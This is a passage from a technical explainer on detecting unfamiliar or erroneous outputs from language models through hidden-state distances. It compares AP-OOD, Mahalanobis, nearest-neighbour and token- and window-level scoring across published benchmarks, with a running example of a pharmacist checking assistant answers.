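The main test used a summariser trained on BBC news, and AP-OOD was trained on 100,000 texts. The OOD texts came from CNN and the Daily Mail, from Newsroom (a collection covering 38 news publications), from Reddit and from chat dialogues. The tables give AUROC and then FPR95, the share of OOD texts wrongly classified as familiar. Deep SVDD is a network trained to map the mean-pooled vectors of familiar texts close to one point.

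With vectors for the articles that the model read:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.690, 92.2% | 0.864, 64.0% | 0.986, 2.4% | 0.998, 0.2% | 0.884, 39.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543, 99.4% | 0.738, 88.5% | 0.945, 51.3% | 0.988, 3.1% | 0.804, 60.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758, 74.2% | 0.914, 36.1% | 0.997, 0.4% | 0.996, 0.7% | 0.916, 27.8% |
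| AP-OOD | 0.975, 12.9% | 0.985, 5.8% | 0.999, 0% | 0.998, 0% | 0.989, 4.7% |

With the summaries that the model wrote, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417, 77.8% | 0.529, 79.4% | 0.826, 48.3% | 0.779, 47.4% | 0.638, 63.2% |
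| Entropy | 0.598, 79.3% | 0.769, 64.7% | 0.934, 30.5% | 0.871, 50.8% | 0.793, 56.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.627, 89.5% | 0.874, 49.1% | 0.971, 12.3% | 0.970, 15.3% | 0.860, 41.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.742, 73.4% | 0.867, 54.3% | 0.958, 17.3% | 0.973, 11.0% | 0.885, 39.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.666, 77.7% | 0.935, 20.7% | 0.976, 9.3% | 0.956, 21.7% | 0.883, 32.3% |
| AP-OOD | 0.935, 29.6% | 0.944, 28.2% | 0.987, 3.2% | 0.989, 4.1% | 0.964, 16.3% |

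AP-OOD cut the average FPR95 from the best competitor's 27.84% to 4.67% on articles, and from 32.33% to 16.26% on summaries. (An abstract Hofmann and colleagues published with the conference version gives 27.77% and 5.91% for summarisation.) Most of the improvement was on text from other news publishers, since simpler scores already detected Reddit posts and chats fairly well.

The researchers isolated the effect of attention by varying $\beta$ and keeping the rest of the method fixed. With $\beta = 0$ (plain averaging), the mean FPR95 was 58.6% on articles and 59.5% on summaries. With $\beta = 0.5$, it was 5.9% and 16.6%. This is strong evidence that the token weights matter. However, the $\beta = 0$ version also did worse than an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it should.

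Hofmann and colleagues describe AP-OOD as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2, which is true of the average AUROC but not of every test. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, FPR95 rose from 11.1% to 63.3% across that range. The researchers chose $\beta$ and the number of directions by checking detection on a sample of web text, so a reviewer would need some unfamiliar texts for tuning even though training uses none.

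The gains were smaller elsewhere. On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD lowered the average FPR95 from 80.3% to 75.3% with source texts and from 77.1% to 70.4% with translations. On translated legal texts, its AUROC was 0.574, below the 0.650 of nearest-neighbour distance. On inputs to Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC from 0.776 for perplexity to 0.867 but lowered FPR95 only from 59.3% to 55.8%.

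All these tests change the source of the text. Replacing a news article with a chat changes most of the text, so AP-OOD does not have to find one unusual phrase. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the attention weights on four OOD summaries and found it hard to trace their novelty to any small set of tokens. The results therefore don't show that AP-OOD can find a single wrong step or a changed dose, though its design allows this in principle.

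### Two studies with opposite results

In Hofmann and colleagues' averages, the Mahalanobis distance performs better than the nearest-neighbour distance on articles but worse on summaries. The worse result on summaries comes mainly from CNN and the Daily Mail; on Newsroom and Reddit, the Mahalanobis distance has a slightly higher AUROC.

The Mahalanobis result on summaries also conflicts with an earlier one. For CNN and the Daily Mail, Ren and colleagues found that the distance's AUROC rose from 0.651 on articles to 0.944 on summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues found that it fell from 0.690 to 0.627. Both groups used mean-pooled vectors and the same type of model for the summaries, and Hofmann and colleagues do not explain the difference.

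One possible cause is the reference set. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to 10,000 human-written summaries. Hofmann and colleagues describe vectors that the decoder generates from the articles, which suggests that the model wrote their 100,000 reference summaries. Poor summaries may stand out more against human writing than against other machine summaries.

The results for the relative Mahalanobis distance fit this explanation. Its AUROC on summaries was 0.958 in the older study and 0.934 in the newer one, so the summary vectors probably contained similar information in both. Subtracting the background distance may have removed most of the effect of using a different reference set. A direct test would score one set of summaries against both kinds of reference set.

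Clusters can also make a nearest-neighbour distance outperform a single Gaussian, but they don't explain this pattern well. Darrin and colleagues saw clusters in the states for the source text, but in the newer study the Mahalanobis distance did better for articles. Because the results are so unstable, neither formula is a safe choice for mean-pooled vectors without a test on the material at hand.

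### Scoring each token before averaging

Another way to keep token-level information is to compute a distance for every token and then average the distances. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, fit a Gaussian to the states of individual tokens and score an answer by

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(h_t).$$

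Squaring each token's deviation before pooling keeps opposite deviations from cancelling. In the two-token example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each point, familiar texts score about 2 and OOD texts about 200. Longer outputs still dilute an error, but from a higher starting level. Along a single direction, assuming independent Gaussian tokens, the error in 10 tokens now stands out by 6.4 standard deviations in a 100-token output and 2.0 in a 1,000-token output.

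Vazhentsev and colleagues used these distances to predict the quality of answers and summaries from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. They measured success by how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as a system discards those with the highest scores. On this scale, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is as good as knowing the quality in advance.

Distances from averaged vectors scored close to or below 0 on most datasets. Token-level distances did better on all but one, usually with states from the middle layers. Building the reference set only from tokens in good answers also helped, raising the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, one of them the medical question collection MedQUAD. For the pharmacist, such a reference set would make repeats of known errors look novel, so she would have to filter them out separately.

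The best results came from a regression that combined relative distances from all layers with the probability of the answer. It was trained on answers of known quality, measured automatically as agreement with a reference answer. On MedQUAD, it scored 0.575 with Llama, compared with 0.356 for the probability alone. But when the researchers trained the regression on other datasets, its score on MedQUAD fell to 0.304, below the probability alone. A reviewer would therefore need labelled answers of the kind she wants to check.

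They also tested single claims within longer texts, which is closer to finding a wrong dose. With Mistral 7B, the trained distance score separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for a simple probability score and 0.716 for a more refined one. Combining the refined score with the distances gave 0.750, so the distances add useful information but are weak on their own.

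### Scoring sentences or windows

Averaging over a whole answer is unnecessary if the aim is to find its most unusual part. A reviewer can divide the answer into sentences, or into windows of a fixed number of tokens, score each one and keep the highest score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines a version for classifiers that give each token a score $c_t$:

$$W(x) = \max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=i}^{i+n-1} c_t,$$

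where $n$ is the window length. Averaging within the window keeps one odd token from deciding the result.

If the 10 shifted tokens from the earlier example fill one 10-token window, the window's mean moves by 3. If tokens are independent, that mean has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the error moves it by 9.5 standard deviations, however long the answer is. If the error is split evenly across two windows, it moves each window's mean by 4.7 standard deviations.

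A drawback of using windows is that a longer answer has more chances to contain an unusual one. Suppose each ordinary window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. An answer with 10 independent windows then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one with 100 windows has a 9.5% chance. Bringing the longer answer back to 1% requires raising the threshold from 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. That increase is small compared with the strength of the signal, so windows are clearly better than averaging in this idealised case.

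For a ranking, the extra chances matter more. Suppose half of the pharmacist's 5,000 answers have 10 windows and half have 100, and none contains an error. About 45 of the 50 highest-ranked answers would be long ones. She can correct for this by converting the score into a probability. If an ordinary window has a probability $p$ of scoring at least as high as the answer's highest window, then the probability that an ordinary answer with $m$ windows does so is

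$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

Ranking answers by this value, lowest first, removes the advantage of longer answers if the windows are independent. Comparing each answer with familiar answers of similar length is safer because it doesn't assume independence.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems when they trained classifiers on Gemini's hidden states to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging diluted harmful content that occupied a small part of a long prompt, and attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long prompts. They did better by taking the highest token score, or the highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens.

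A novelty score may benefit less than a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to give harmless tokens low scores, however rare they are. A distance-based score doesn't use labels, so the most unusual window in a medical answer could be a rare drug name or a web address. One remedy is to use the windows only to choose passages for closer reading. Kramár and colleagues passed uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of the total, to a language model, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

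Splitting an answer into sentences can also remove the context that makes a sentence wrong. "Take 50 mg twice a day" may be wrong for the drug in question but appear in a correct reviewed answer about another drug. A sentence encoder that processes the sentence alone will then give it a nearest-neighbour distance of 0. Running the whole answer through a model before pooling the states within each sentence preserves some of that context.

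Omissions are harder still to detect. If an assistant copies a reviewed answer but leaves out the warning about alcohol, every remaining sentence may look familiar, and the highest window score won't reflect the missing warning. To find the omission, the pharmacist's software would have to check whether each sentence of the closest reviewed answer has a counterpart in the new one.
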